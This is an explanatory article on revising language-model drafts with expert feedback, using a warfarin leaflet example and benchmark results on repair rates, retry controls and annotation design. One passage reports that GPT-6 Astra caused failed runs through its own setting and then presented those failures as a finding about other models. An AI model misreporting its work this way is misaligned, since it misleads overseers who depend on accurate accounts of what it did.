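# Revising language-model drafts with expert feedback: annotations, refinement prompts and the number of rounds

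## How the revision loop works and how it is measured

In expert-guided revision, a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes a draft, someone who knows the subject marks what is wrong with it, and the model writes a new version using the comments. The cycle can repeat until the expert is satisfied or runs out of time. Lawyers, clinicians and software engineers already work like this, and ordinary users often ask for revisions too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, found some kind of revision request in about 10% of 159,134 queries from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

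Revision does not always improve a draft. A model may correct the sentence the expert objected to but lose a sound one elsewhere, so anyone using the method needs to know what each new version gained and lost.

For example, a pharmacist might use a language model to write a patient leaflet for warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The hospital has a rubric, a list of 20 separate requirements for the leaflet, such as telling patients what to do about a missed dose, which painkillers to avoid and which signs of bleeding need urgent care. The model's first version, draft 0, meets 12 of the 20. The pharmacist writes annotations, which are comments tied to a particular place in the draft or a particular requirement. One reads, "This tells patients to take two tablets after a missed dose. Say never to double up." The pharmacist then sends the model a refinement prompt, a message containing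 the draft, the annotations and instructions for revising, and the model returns draft 1. A round is one cycle of feedback followed by one new draft, so draft 0 does not count as a round.

The loop is a form of human oversight because a qualified person reads the output before anyone relies on it and can send it back or throw it away. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act lists the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" among the powers of people overseeing AI systems classed as high-risk.

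### The loop in symbols

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, write the process in two lines:

y₀ = M(x)

yₜ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁), for t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here x is the user's original task, M is the model, y₀ is draft 0, and yₜ is the draft after t rounds. The letter f stands for feedback, so f₀ is the set of annotations on draft 0. The model writes draft t from the task, every earlier draft and the feedback on each. The leaflet's draft 2 is therefore M(x, y₀, f₀, y₁, f₁), and the model's input still includes the dangerous sentence about doubling up, even if draft 1 removed it. Some systems pass on only the latest draft with the most recent comments.

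A third line defines the feedback as fᵢ = F(x, yᵢ), where F is the person or system that reads the task x and draft yᵢ and comments on the draft.

Published experiments number their drafts differently. Choi and colleagues start at 0, as above, but many others call the first version turn 1 or attempt 1. In papers that start at 1, a score "at turn 5" is for a draft that has been through four rounds of revision.

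### Who or what gives the feedback

In the leaflet example F is a human expert, as in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), where subject experts wrote open-ended critiques of model answers to 50 queries and a model used them to revise the answers. Experts are slow and expensive, so most experiments replace them with simulated feedback, written by a program or a second model. The simulated expert often has information that no working expert would have. For most of their tests, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the correct answer and had it point out the earliest serious error without disclosing the solution. A pharmacist simulated this way would never overlook a requirement, because it would have the list of all 20 with a mark beside each.

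Simulators also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the role of customer across 165 airline and retail service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, tended to give all their information at the start and showed little realistic frustration, and the AI agent serving them succeeded more often than it did with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The participants were crowd workers acting as customers, not specialists correcting a document, so the gap may be a different size for a pharmacist, though it is probably in the same direction.

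The gap also varies between simulators. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Xindi Huang (2026) found that, of the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after an assistant challenged their position and 8.2% after it endorsed their position. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, while three others came close to the human pattern. Telling a model to behave like an expert is not enough either. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared peer reviews by people with reviews by the model Gemma. Human reviewers scored 0.437 on a measure of forward-looking guidance, while Gemma scored 0.364 with an ordinary prompt and only 0.307 with a prompt asking for expert reviewing.

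Experiments with simulated feedback are therefore best read as tests of how well a model carries out clear and correct comments. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when a busy specialist writes comments that are vague, incomplete or sometimes mistaken.

F can also be an automatic test. These are common in software, where a program runs the code and reports what failed. For the leaflet, a program could check the reading level or the presence of an emergency number, but it could hardly judge whether the advice on bleeding is sound. Well-built tests give the same result every time, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a failing test can expose a symptom without its cause. A test with a wrong expected value is worse, since it can lead successive revisions further from correct behaviour. A pharmacist can also be wrong, but can explain a comment when the new draft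 looks odd.

Finally, in self-revision, the model comments on its own draft or is simply told to look again, so no outside information enters the loop. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the difficulty to shared blind spots, meaning that the model cannot correct an error caused by a gap in its own knowledge. For example, if the model has no information about an interaction between warfarin and a herbal remedy, it will not add the warning to the leaflet when it rereads the draft.

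### Early hopes for self-revision

Self-revision nevertheless drew much of the early interest, because it takes up nobody's time. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a single model writes an answer, criticises it and uses the criticism to rewrite it, and they reported gains over one-shot answers. Later that year Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-revision on reasoning questions and found that it lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% at the first answer to 89.0% after two rounds of self-revision. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on the same problems, but rose to 84.3% when the experimenters used the known answers to stop revision as soon as an answer was right. All these scores are for the latest answer. Stopping at that point kept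 the model from revising correct answers, which the models could not reliably identify without the known answers.

Results from newer models weaken that finding but do not overturn it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, one round of self-revision. With the models pooled, scores rose on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic problems whose answers are easy to check, where revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. They did not test long-form writing. Lee and colleagues included essays and legal questions in their benchmark, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 percentage points over four rounds of self-revision. When the feedback instead listed the rubric items that the draft had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by 79.7 points over four rounds, to 98.4%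 for the latest draft. That feedback was simulated, and an AI grader, GPT-4.1, marked the drafts. For a leaflet, which is more like those essays than a logic problem, outside comments still look far more useful than asking the model to revise without feedback.

### Revising the draft, the instructions or the model

Huang and colleagues also found that some of the gains attributed to revision came from an unclear first instruction. One Self-Refine task asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the requirement to include all of them was made clear only at the revision stage. In the original results, self-revision raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first instruction, GPT-3.5 reached 81.8% in draft 0, and self-revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

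A fault in a draft can be addressed by revising the draft, rewriting the instructions x or retraining the model M. Revision adds feedback but leaves x and M unchanged, so it benefits only that document. Rewriting the instructions replaces x with a better x′ and starts again from a new draft 0, and the improvement carries over to every later leaflet that uses x′. Retraining adjusts the internal parameters of M and can affect everything the model writes afterwards. If the painkiller warning is missing from one leaflet, an annotation from the pharmacist is enough, but if it is missing from every leaflet, it belongs in x. A pharmacist usually cannot retrain the model, and the revision loop does not require it.

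### Measuring a round

Draft 0 fails eight requirements, and the pharmacist has time to write one comment on each of five. Draft 1 carries out four of the five comments in full. The fifth asked for the schedule of blood tests, but draft 1 mentions the tests without saying how often they take place. Draft 1 also meets one of the three failed requirements that had no comment, because the model simplified some difficult wording while revising. It does worse on two requirements that draft 0 met, omitting the storage instructions and listing two signs of bleeding instead of five.

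| Requirements in draft 0 | Number | Met in full by draft 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not met, annotated | 5 | 4 |
| Not met, no annotation | 3 | 1 |
| Met | 12 | 10 |
| All | 20 | 15 |

The incorporation rate is the share of requested changes that the next draft makes in full. Here it is 4 out of 5, or 80%, because the half-finished change about blood tests counts as not made.

The repair rate is the share of all unmet requirements that the next draft meets, whether or not a reviewer commented on them. Here it is (4 + 1) out of 8, or 62.5%. It is lower than the incorporation rate mostly because the pharmacist did not comment on three faults, which is a limit of the feedback rather than the model.

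The break rate is the share of requirements already met that the next draft meets less well or not at all. For the leaflet, that is 2 out of 12, or about 17%. The incorporation and break rates come from Mr Dre, the report-revision benchmark introduced in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's break rate also counts requirements that the earlier draft had met only in part. If the earlier draft had partly met two of the eight requirements it failed, and neither got worse, the benchmark's formula would give 2 out of 14, or about 14%.

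Repairs and breaks together determine whether the draft improved. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the relation for answers that are simply right or wrong, and it holds equally for requirements:

change in share met = (share unmet × repair rate) − (share met × break rate)

For the leaflet, this is 0.40 × 0.625 − 0.60 × 0.167, or 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which is the gain from 12 to 15 of the 20 requirements. The same two rates would make a better draft worse. If a draft met 18 requirements at first, a round would repair 1.25 on average and break 3.

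Zhang's own data, from open-weight models after one round of self-revision, show that the change in accuracy depends heavily on how many first answers were right. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 230 of its 1,319 first answers had been right. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 2,921 of its 3,270 first answers had been right.

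Each of these rates requires a grader to mark both drafts against the whole rubric, including the parts without comments. In many of the experiments, the grader is another language model.

Revision over several rounds is also measured by success within K attempts, which Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) define in *Seq@K*. This is the share of tasks on which at least one of the first K drafts passes, where the model receives feedback after each failure and stops at the first pass. K includes draft 0, so three attempts mean two rounds. The older measure Pass@K also allows K attempts, but the model makes each one from x without seeing the others or any feedback.

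Suppose the pharmacist continues, and draft 2 meets 18 of the 20 requirements but draft 3 meets only 17. If a pass requires all 20, the leaflet has not passed after four attempts. If the hospital accepts 18, the leaflet passes within three attempts, and the pharmacist would have stopped at draft 2. If the hospital runs ten leaflets and four of them reach 18 by draft 2, the success rate within three attempts is 40%.

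The drop from 18 to 17 shows why results over several rounds depend on which draft is scored. The latest draft scores 17 and the best draft so far scores 18, and a best-so-far score can never fall, even if later rounds make the draft worse. Yen and colleagues also take their repair figure from the best later attempt. If draft 2 meets seven of the eight requirements that draft 0 failed, their figure for the leaflet is 87.5%, compared with 62.5% for draft 1.

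## What expert feedback adds to simply trying again

Suppose the pharmacist returns the warfarin leaflet with five comments and draft 1 is better. The comments may have caused the improvement, or a second attempt without them may have been enough. Language models generate text partly at random, so two drafts written from the same instructions will differ, and either may meet requirements that the other misses. Another attempt costs very little compared with an hour of a pharmacist's time, so the comments are worth writing only if they achieve more than that attempt would.

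When researchers have compared feedback with simply trying again, feedback has done better by anywhere from 3 to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model and on how much the feedback revealed. However, that feedback came from ordinary users or from programs with access to the marking criteria. The researchers who recruited professionals to criticise drafts did not test a plain retry.

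### The retry control

A fair test needs a retry control, which is a second attempt by the same model at the same task, with the same tools and the same allowance of time and text, but without feedback. Let p₀ be the share of drafts that pass at first, p_R the share that pass after a retry, and p_F the share that pass after a round of feedback. Then

p_F − p₀ = (p_R − p₀) + (p_F − p_R)

A before-and-after study measures only the total gain, which combines the benefit of a second try with what the feedback adds. If 40 of 100 leaflets pass at draft 0, 50 pass after a retry without comments and 65 pass after a round of comments, the total gain is 25 leaflets, of which 10 come from the second try and 15 from the comments.

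The model can retry by starting over from the original instructions, which lets it abandon a poor approach, or by revising its own draft without comments. Lee and colleagues used self-revision as their control, as did Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. Alexander's experiment on data-science tasks also includes a no-feedback control.

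Retries also take some expert time. Somebody has to decide which drafts need another attempt and which version to keep, and if the pharmacist asks for five leaflets instead of one, somebody has to read all five.

### Freelance jobs with human reviewers

Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, ran a test with professional reviewers, described in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose 322 simple, well-defined, fixed-price jobs that clients had posted and paid for, in fields including engineering, accounting, marketing, translation and writing. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria that a reviewer could check quickly, such as a length of between 90 and 120 words, and labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

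Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 attempted the jobs with the same simple agent program and no web access. A human freelancer then marked and commented on every criterion. The reviewers came from two broad pools, general and technical, so the person marking a translation may not have been a translator. When a submission failed, the model could try again with the comments and its earlier work. A job counted as complete only if the submission met every critical and important criterion.

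| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Not every failed job got a second attempt. For Claude, the published rates work out to about 159 second attempts for 194 failures. The completion rates after one round would probably have been somewhat higher if all the failed jobs had been revised. These rates also count every job that passed at the first attempt as completed, because those jobs were not revised.

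Yi and colleagues did not have the models retry the failed jobs without feedback, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of feedback from that of a second chance. If every job were equally hard and every attempt independent, a plain retry would complete the failed jobs as often as the first attempt completed all jobs: 39.8% for Claude, 19.9% for Gemini and 19.6% for GPT-5. These figures are all higher than the rates the models achieved with comments. Failed jobs are surely harder than average, so a real retry would have done worse. But nobody measured how much worse, so the comments could account for most of the gain or very little of it.

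Marking errors add to the uncertainty. One wrong mark on an important criterion is enough to fail a job, and the team did not measure how often two reviewers would agree. Some jobs may have passed the second time because the reviewer was more lenient.

The gains also varied by field. Claude's completion rate rose from 56% to 60% on the 91 engineering jobs, but from 32% to 47% on the 59 sales and marketing jobs. On the engineering jobs, a second attempt with comments brought Gemini from 33% to 56% and GPT-5 from 30% to 51%, both roughly equal to Claude's initial rate.

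Only Claude went on to a third attempt. To predict how the other two would have done, the team fitted a curve to Claude's three completion rates:

completion after k attempts = p_max × (1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k))

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expression in the outer brackets is the chance of at least one success among k attempts drawn at random from a pool of n, of which c succeeded. The factor p_max is a ceiling that allows for jobs the model cannot do however often it tries, perhaps because it lacks a tool. The fit put this ceiling at 57%, about six points above Claude's result after one round. That estimate is very rough because the team fitted a curve with three adjustable values to three points. The formula is also adapted from Pass@K, which measures repeated attempts without feedback, so it treats a round of expert comments as another independent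 attempt.

Upwork sells human work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI does better with paid human help. Yi and colleagues credit human feedback for the gains when they present their results, and mention only among the limitations that they had no control in which the AI tried again without feedback. UpBench is good evidence that a second attempt with comments completes more real jobs, but poor evidence of how much of the improvement comes from the reviewer's comments.

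### Specialists and weak medical answers

Two medical studies are closer to the pharmacist's situation, because medical specialists judged both the weak answers and the revisions. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1*, put 59 urology questions to four models, 34 on routine practice and 25 on recent changes to guidelines. Six urologists each scored every answer from 1 to 5, for a total out of 30. Answers that scored below 10 in total went back to the model with a brief critique and an instruction to review and correct any errors. Two weeks later, the same urologists scored the new answers without knowing whether they were reading originals or revisions.

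Revised answers scored an average of 6.2 points higher for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, 5.2 for ordinary o3-mini, 4.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.1 for DeepSeek-V3, whose gains were not statistically significant. One critique made bad answers passable, but even the best group of revisions had a median of 15, below the same model's median of 22 across all the routine questions.

The size of the gains is hard to trust, however, because some of the published figures contradict each other. In one table, the lowest score for any guideline question is 10, which would leave no guideline answers below the cut-off. But another table gives before-and-after results for guideline answers with median starting scores of 5 to 8.

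Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and o1 on 70 questions about cell death in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Four specialists scored the answers out of 20. The models revised answers that scored below 12 after receiving a short note on the main error, without citations or detailed hints. The specialists then scored the revisions without seeing the first scores. Average scores rose from 7.0 to 12.5 for ChatGPT-3.5, from 9.0 to 16.75 for ChatGPT-4 and from 10.0 to 19.5 for o1.

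These are large gains, but the paper lists only 13 revised answers (six for ChatGPT-3.5, five for ChatGPT-4 and two for o1). The averages do not always match the list. The two o1 answers started at 11 and 12, which average 11.5. The answer that scored 12 also should not have gone back for revision. All six ChatGPT-3.5 answers gained exactly six points, which would be a strange coincidence if four people marked them independently.

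Even with perfect figures, one round without a control could show only that a model can produce a better answer after a specialist's comment, not that it needed the comment. Blind marking stops the specialists from favouring an answer because they know it is a revision, but it does not correct for the researchers' decision to send back only the lowest-scoring answers. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as a poor answer, either in what the model happened to write or in how the markers happened to read it. Bad luck tends not to repeat, so some of the weakest answers would have scored higher on a second try even if the critique had been blank, an effect known as regression to the mean.

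The urologists could easily have added a control. Their prompt already contained a general instruction to correct any errors, so they could have sent half of the weak answers back with only that instruction and compared the two halves.

### Feedback against self-revision

RefineBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, compares self-revision with revision guided by feedback. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, about a third of them in mathematics, and each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. The team tested 34 models both ways, for up to four rounds, with the feedback covering the items that the latest draft had failed. The table gives the percentage of latest drafts that met every checklist item, as marked by GPT-4.1.

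| Model | Draft 0 | Self-revision, 1 round | Self-revision, 4 rounds | Feedback, 1 round | Feedback, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

The resources were not quite equal, because a model could end self-revision when it judged its answer finished, and most stopped around the third or fourth draft. That difference hardly matters when the gap is this wide. The source of the feedback matters much more, because the comments came straight from the grader's checklist and so described exactly what would earn a pass.

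In another experiment, the team gave models the whole checklist without telling them which items their drafts had failed. After one round, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 70.7% of the time with the checklist alone, 76.4% with feedback and 30.7% with neither. Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better with the checklist alone (45.0%) than with feedback (43.2%). Most of the first round's gain therefore came from learning the marking criteria, which the researchers could have put in the original instructions. Feedback on the draft mattered more in later rounds. By the fourth, Gemini passed 94.7% of the time with feedback and 75.8% with the checklist alone.

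When the feedback covered only half of the checklist items, models fixed those items and made much less progress on the rest. A pharmacist who comments without seeing the marking rubric will also miss some items, so the advantage of expert feedback over self-revision should be smaller than in the table.

Some of the feedback in the September 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues came from real people, though they were ordinary users rather than experts. A model received a faulty answer and revised it once, either with feedback or without. The team created 2,000 of the faulty answers by planting errors in answers to hard questions about software, mathematics and logic. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account. Simulated feedback explained how to fix each planted error. The team also collected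 1,000 cases in which real users had objected to an answer or asked for a correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

| Faults | Revising model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real user feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
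| Real user feedback | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Gemini, the larger model, found and fixed most of the planted errors without help. The team also tried vaguer feedback on a smaller sample of these errors. Gemini reached 92.8% when told the problem but not the solution, and 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong. About a third of the benefit of full feedback therefore came from knowing that there was a mistake.

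The results for real users are less secure. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions, and agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real feedback. The judge also assessed whether a revision had dealt with the user's complaint, and a model given the complaint will tend to deal with it even if the user was wrong. This probably inflates the 89% and the 53%.

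When the judge compared the two revisions as wholes, its verdicts changed, and for the real cases it more often chose the revision written without feedback. Even where only the revision with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge picked it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards stylistic changes, which they think explains why earlier researchers found user feedback unhelpful. They may be right, but some revisions could also have fixed the reported fault and damaged something else, which their annotators could not rule out. In a similar comparison of leaflets, it would be safer to mark each requirement separately, because the judge could prefer a smoother draft overall even if it gave the wrong dose.

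### Stronger models and missing knowledge

One could conclude from these results that feedback mainly helps weak models. On the planted errors, its benefit fell from 35 points for Qwen to 9 for Gemini, and the best models of late 2026 are stronger than either. Some work no longer needs comments at all. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own office tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

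Experts can supply facts, standards and local knowledge that a model cannot get by trying again. If a hospital moved its blood-testing clinic last month, the model cannot work out the new address by rereading its draft leaflet. It will leave the address out or make one up, however many times it tries.

The planted errors hardly test what expert feedback adds to a retry. A strong model, o3, wrote the original answers, and the team assumed they were sound before adding errors, so fixing them mostly took care rather than new information. The real cases also leave out much of what an expert might contribute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and this filter excluded more than half of the feedback collected. A model that simply tries again is least likely to guess that kind of comment. For work that depends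 on local requirements, the 19-point figure for Gemini may well understate the benefit of feedback.

Stronger models need fewer comments and also make better use of the ones they get. On the real cases, unaided revision left 30% of issues unresolved for Gemini and 74% for Qwen. Feedback reduced Gemini's share by 19 points, or nearly two-thirds, and Qwen's by 27 points, or just over a third. RefineBench shows the same pattern, with Llama-3.1-8B passing only 30.1% of the time after four rounds of explicit feedback.

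Epoch's tests suggest that drafts from the newest models still leave an expert a lot to correct. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of 11 realistic tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues note that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

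A colleague could have explained some of the October mistakes in a sentence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about those models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

Epoch tested what models could do on their own, so its scores show how much needs fixing but not whether comments would fix more than a retry. A retry alone might fix some of the problems. For example, GPT-6 Astra could have raised the limit on text, which it had set too low. A retry would probably help less with the chart, since Fable had already seen what Epoch wanted.

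Someone also has to choose among the retries, and a model does this less reliably when it needs feedback to fix the error itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between two revisions by Qwen, only one of which had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of pairs when it could fix the error without feedback, but in 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

Experts can also supply some of their knowledge before the first draft. The clinic's new address and the 20 requirements, for example, belong in the instructions for draft 0. Having a recent model revise that draft once unaided takes little effort, and can be tried before the pharmacist reads anything. The pharmacist can then concentrate on faults the model is unlikely to detect, such as a plausible but wrong dose, or a sentence that patients at this hospital regularly misunderstand.

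## Writing annotations that a model can act on

After finding the faults that the model is likely to miss, the pharmacist has to describe them in a way the model can use. The pharmacist must decide where to attach each comment, how much to say, what the model should leave alone and how many comments to send together. Experiments give good guidance on some of these decisions and almost none on others. The best-supported advice is to write down the standard that the draft fails to meet, because models are poor at inferring it from a general criticism.

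### Where to attach the comment

An annotation should quote the exact words it concerns. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes a writing tool in which a model attaches its comments to passages copied word for word from the document. The tool filters out any comment whose quoted passage is not in the document. When a phrase occurs more than once, the tool includes more of the surrounding text, because attaching the comment to the first occurrence may put it in the wrong place. A pharmacist can do the same by quoting a whole sentence or adding the section heading, since "take your tablet" may appear four times in one leaflet.

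Direct evidence for anchoring comes from software. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested seven models on 36 flawed scripts in the statistical programming language R. The models received the same list of changes either attached to the relevant lines or written as one general prompt. Anchoring made the results more correct and the editing cheaper on large files, the longest over 1,000 lines. The benefit may be small for a two-page leaflet, where there is little text to search, and larger for a long clinical guideline.

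A missing fact has no words to quote. The pharmacist can attach that comment to the sentence the new text should follow.

### Naming the fault and the fix

*EvoIdeator* (2026), which describes a system for improving research proposals, sets out a compact format for comments:

f(y) = {(sₖ, lₖ, δₖ)} for every criterion k that draft y fails

Each comment has three parts: the offending passage (s), a description of the issue (l) and the smallest edit that would correct it (δ). In the system that uses this notation, a model writes the comments from a checklist. A human expert's annotation often needs a fourth part, the standard itself, because the expert may never have written the checklist down.

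Two experiments from September 2026 measured how much each extra piece of information in feedback helps. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) had four models translate English into signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher when feedback identified the error than when the models were told only that the answer was wrong and to try again. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, gained the most, about 26 points each.

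Don-Yehiya and colleagues used planted errors and simulated feedback to compare naming a problem with giving its solution. Compared with revising unaided, the small model Qwen3-8B resolved about 10 percentage points more of the errors when told only that something was wrong, 17 points more when told the problem and 32 points more when told the solution. Giving the solution therefore helped this weak model nearly twice as much as naming the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash, adding the solution increased the share of errors resolved by only three points.

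### Stating the standard

The fullest evidence on standards comes from experiments that Yen and colleagues published in October 2026, which introduced Seq@K, the success rate within K attempts. They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. Two benchmarks covered coding, and the others covered instruction following, health questions, research tasks, specialist knowledge and the application of supplied rules. In most runs, a model had five attempts. After each failure, it received only a verdict, raw output from the tests or the grader, or a critique written by a language model.

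The central comparison used five models, with 30 specialist-knowledge tasks for each. Only some critics could see the grading rubric. Of the criteria that draft 0 failed, the table gives the percentage that the best later draft met, according to AI graders.

| Revising model | Independent retries | Bare verdict | Critic without the rubric | Critic with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 |
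| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| All five | 36.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

Overall, models repaired no more with a critique from a model that did not know the criteria than they did by starting again. These critiques helped some models and hurt others. Gemini repaired 11 points more with them than by starting again, and Opus 11 points less. When the critique came from a model that knew the criteria, models repaired twice as much. Models given only the verdict repaired slightly less than they did by starting again, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

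The informed critics had an advantage because they worked from the grader's list. That matters less for the pharmacist, since the leaflet has to meet the pharmacist's own standards. If the hospital wants text that an 11-year-old could read and the pharmacist writes "too complicated", the model has to guess how simple the text should be, and may shorten the leaflet instead of changing its vocabulary. The model wouldn't have to guess if the pharmacist wrote "Use words an 11-year-old would know".

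The experiment only approximates the case of an expert with unstated standards. A pharmacist who never writes the standards down still uses them to choose which faults to mention, but the uninformed critics did not have them. All the critics were models, and two of the five revising models wrote their own informed critiques. How well a human expert's partly stated standards would work remains unmeasured.

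Models can guess some of what people want. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tested whether a model could predict a user's next edit request within five guesses. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded for 66% of requests that contained one requirement, but for 13% of those with three or more. About half the real requests had one requirement. An expert with a single obvious complaint can therefore keep the annotation brief, but one with several standards in mind should write them all down.

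Informed comments do not guarantee a finished draft either. With them, Opus met every criterion within five attempts on 50% of the specialist tasks, compared with 7% for independent retries.

On coding tasks, telling a model only that its code had failed sometimes helped. Within five attempts on HumanEval Pro, a set of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.8% with independent retries, 61.7% when told only that its code had failed, and 97.5% when shown up to two failed tests with the expected and actual results. In the same three conditions, Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 32.5%, 32.5% and 45.8%. Apparently, Sonnet could work out a likely cause from knowing only that the code had failed, but Qwen could not. The test output did not explain how to repair the code, so for a strong model an example of the correct result may help as much as a written instruction.

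The Seq@K results also suggest trying a model with feedback before choosing it for this work. On the instruction-following benchmark, Sonnet had the lowest success rate of seven models with independent retries (50%) but tied for first with raw grader feedback (100%). Across 26 pairings of model and benchmark, the gain from independent retries was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08). Yen and colleagues then simulated choosing among four models using ten sample tasks. On new HumanEval Pro problems, the model chosen by a short trial with feedback solved 96.8% on average, compared with 70.8% for the model chosen by independent retries.

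Models also differed in how quickly they used feedback. On the specialist tasks, Gemini made 86% of its improvement in the first round, while Opus made a third of its improvement in that round and was still improving in the fourth. Replacing the earlier drafts with a summary lowered success by 14.4 points on the health benchmark and by 6 to 7 points on the specialist and research tasks, but made little difference on coding or instruction following.

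### Expert and novice comments

Older coding experiments show a similar advantage for informed feedback. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 1,140 Python problems with nine combinations of compiler messages, test results and written comments. GPT-4o wrote all the comments, in the role of either a novice or an expert. The novice put the error messages and test results into words and sometimes guessed at a fix. The expert compared the model's code with a correct solution and explained what to change. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by any draft within ten rounds.

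| Feedback | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (draft 0) | 50.8 | 45.4 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Full test results | 67.6 | 64.8 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Full test results and novice comments | 69.6 | 70.8 | 48.2 | 54.3 |
| Expert comments, no test results | 82.3 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 75.9 |
| Full test results and expert comments | 86.2 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 57.1 |

Novice comments were most useful to models that gained little from the raw test results. DeepSeek-Coder gained only two points from the tests alone, but nearly 11 more when the novice restated them in ordinary language. GPT-4o gained two points from the same comments. The novice's comments added essentially nothing for any model when there were only compiler messages to restate.

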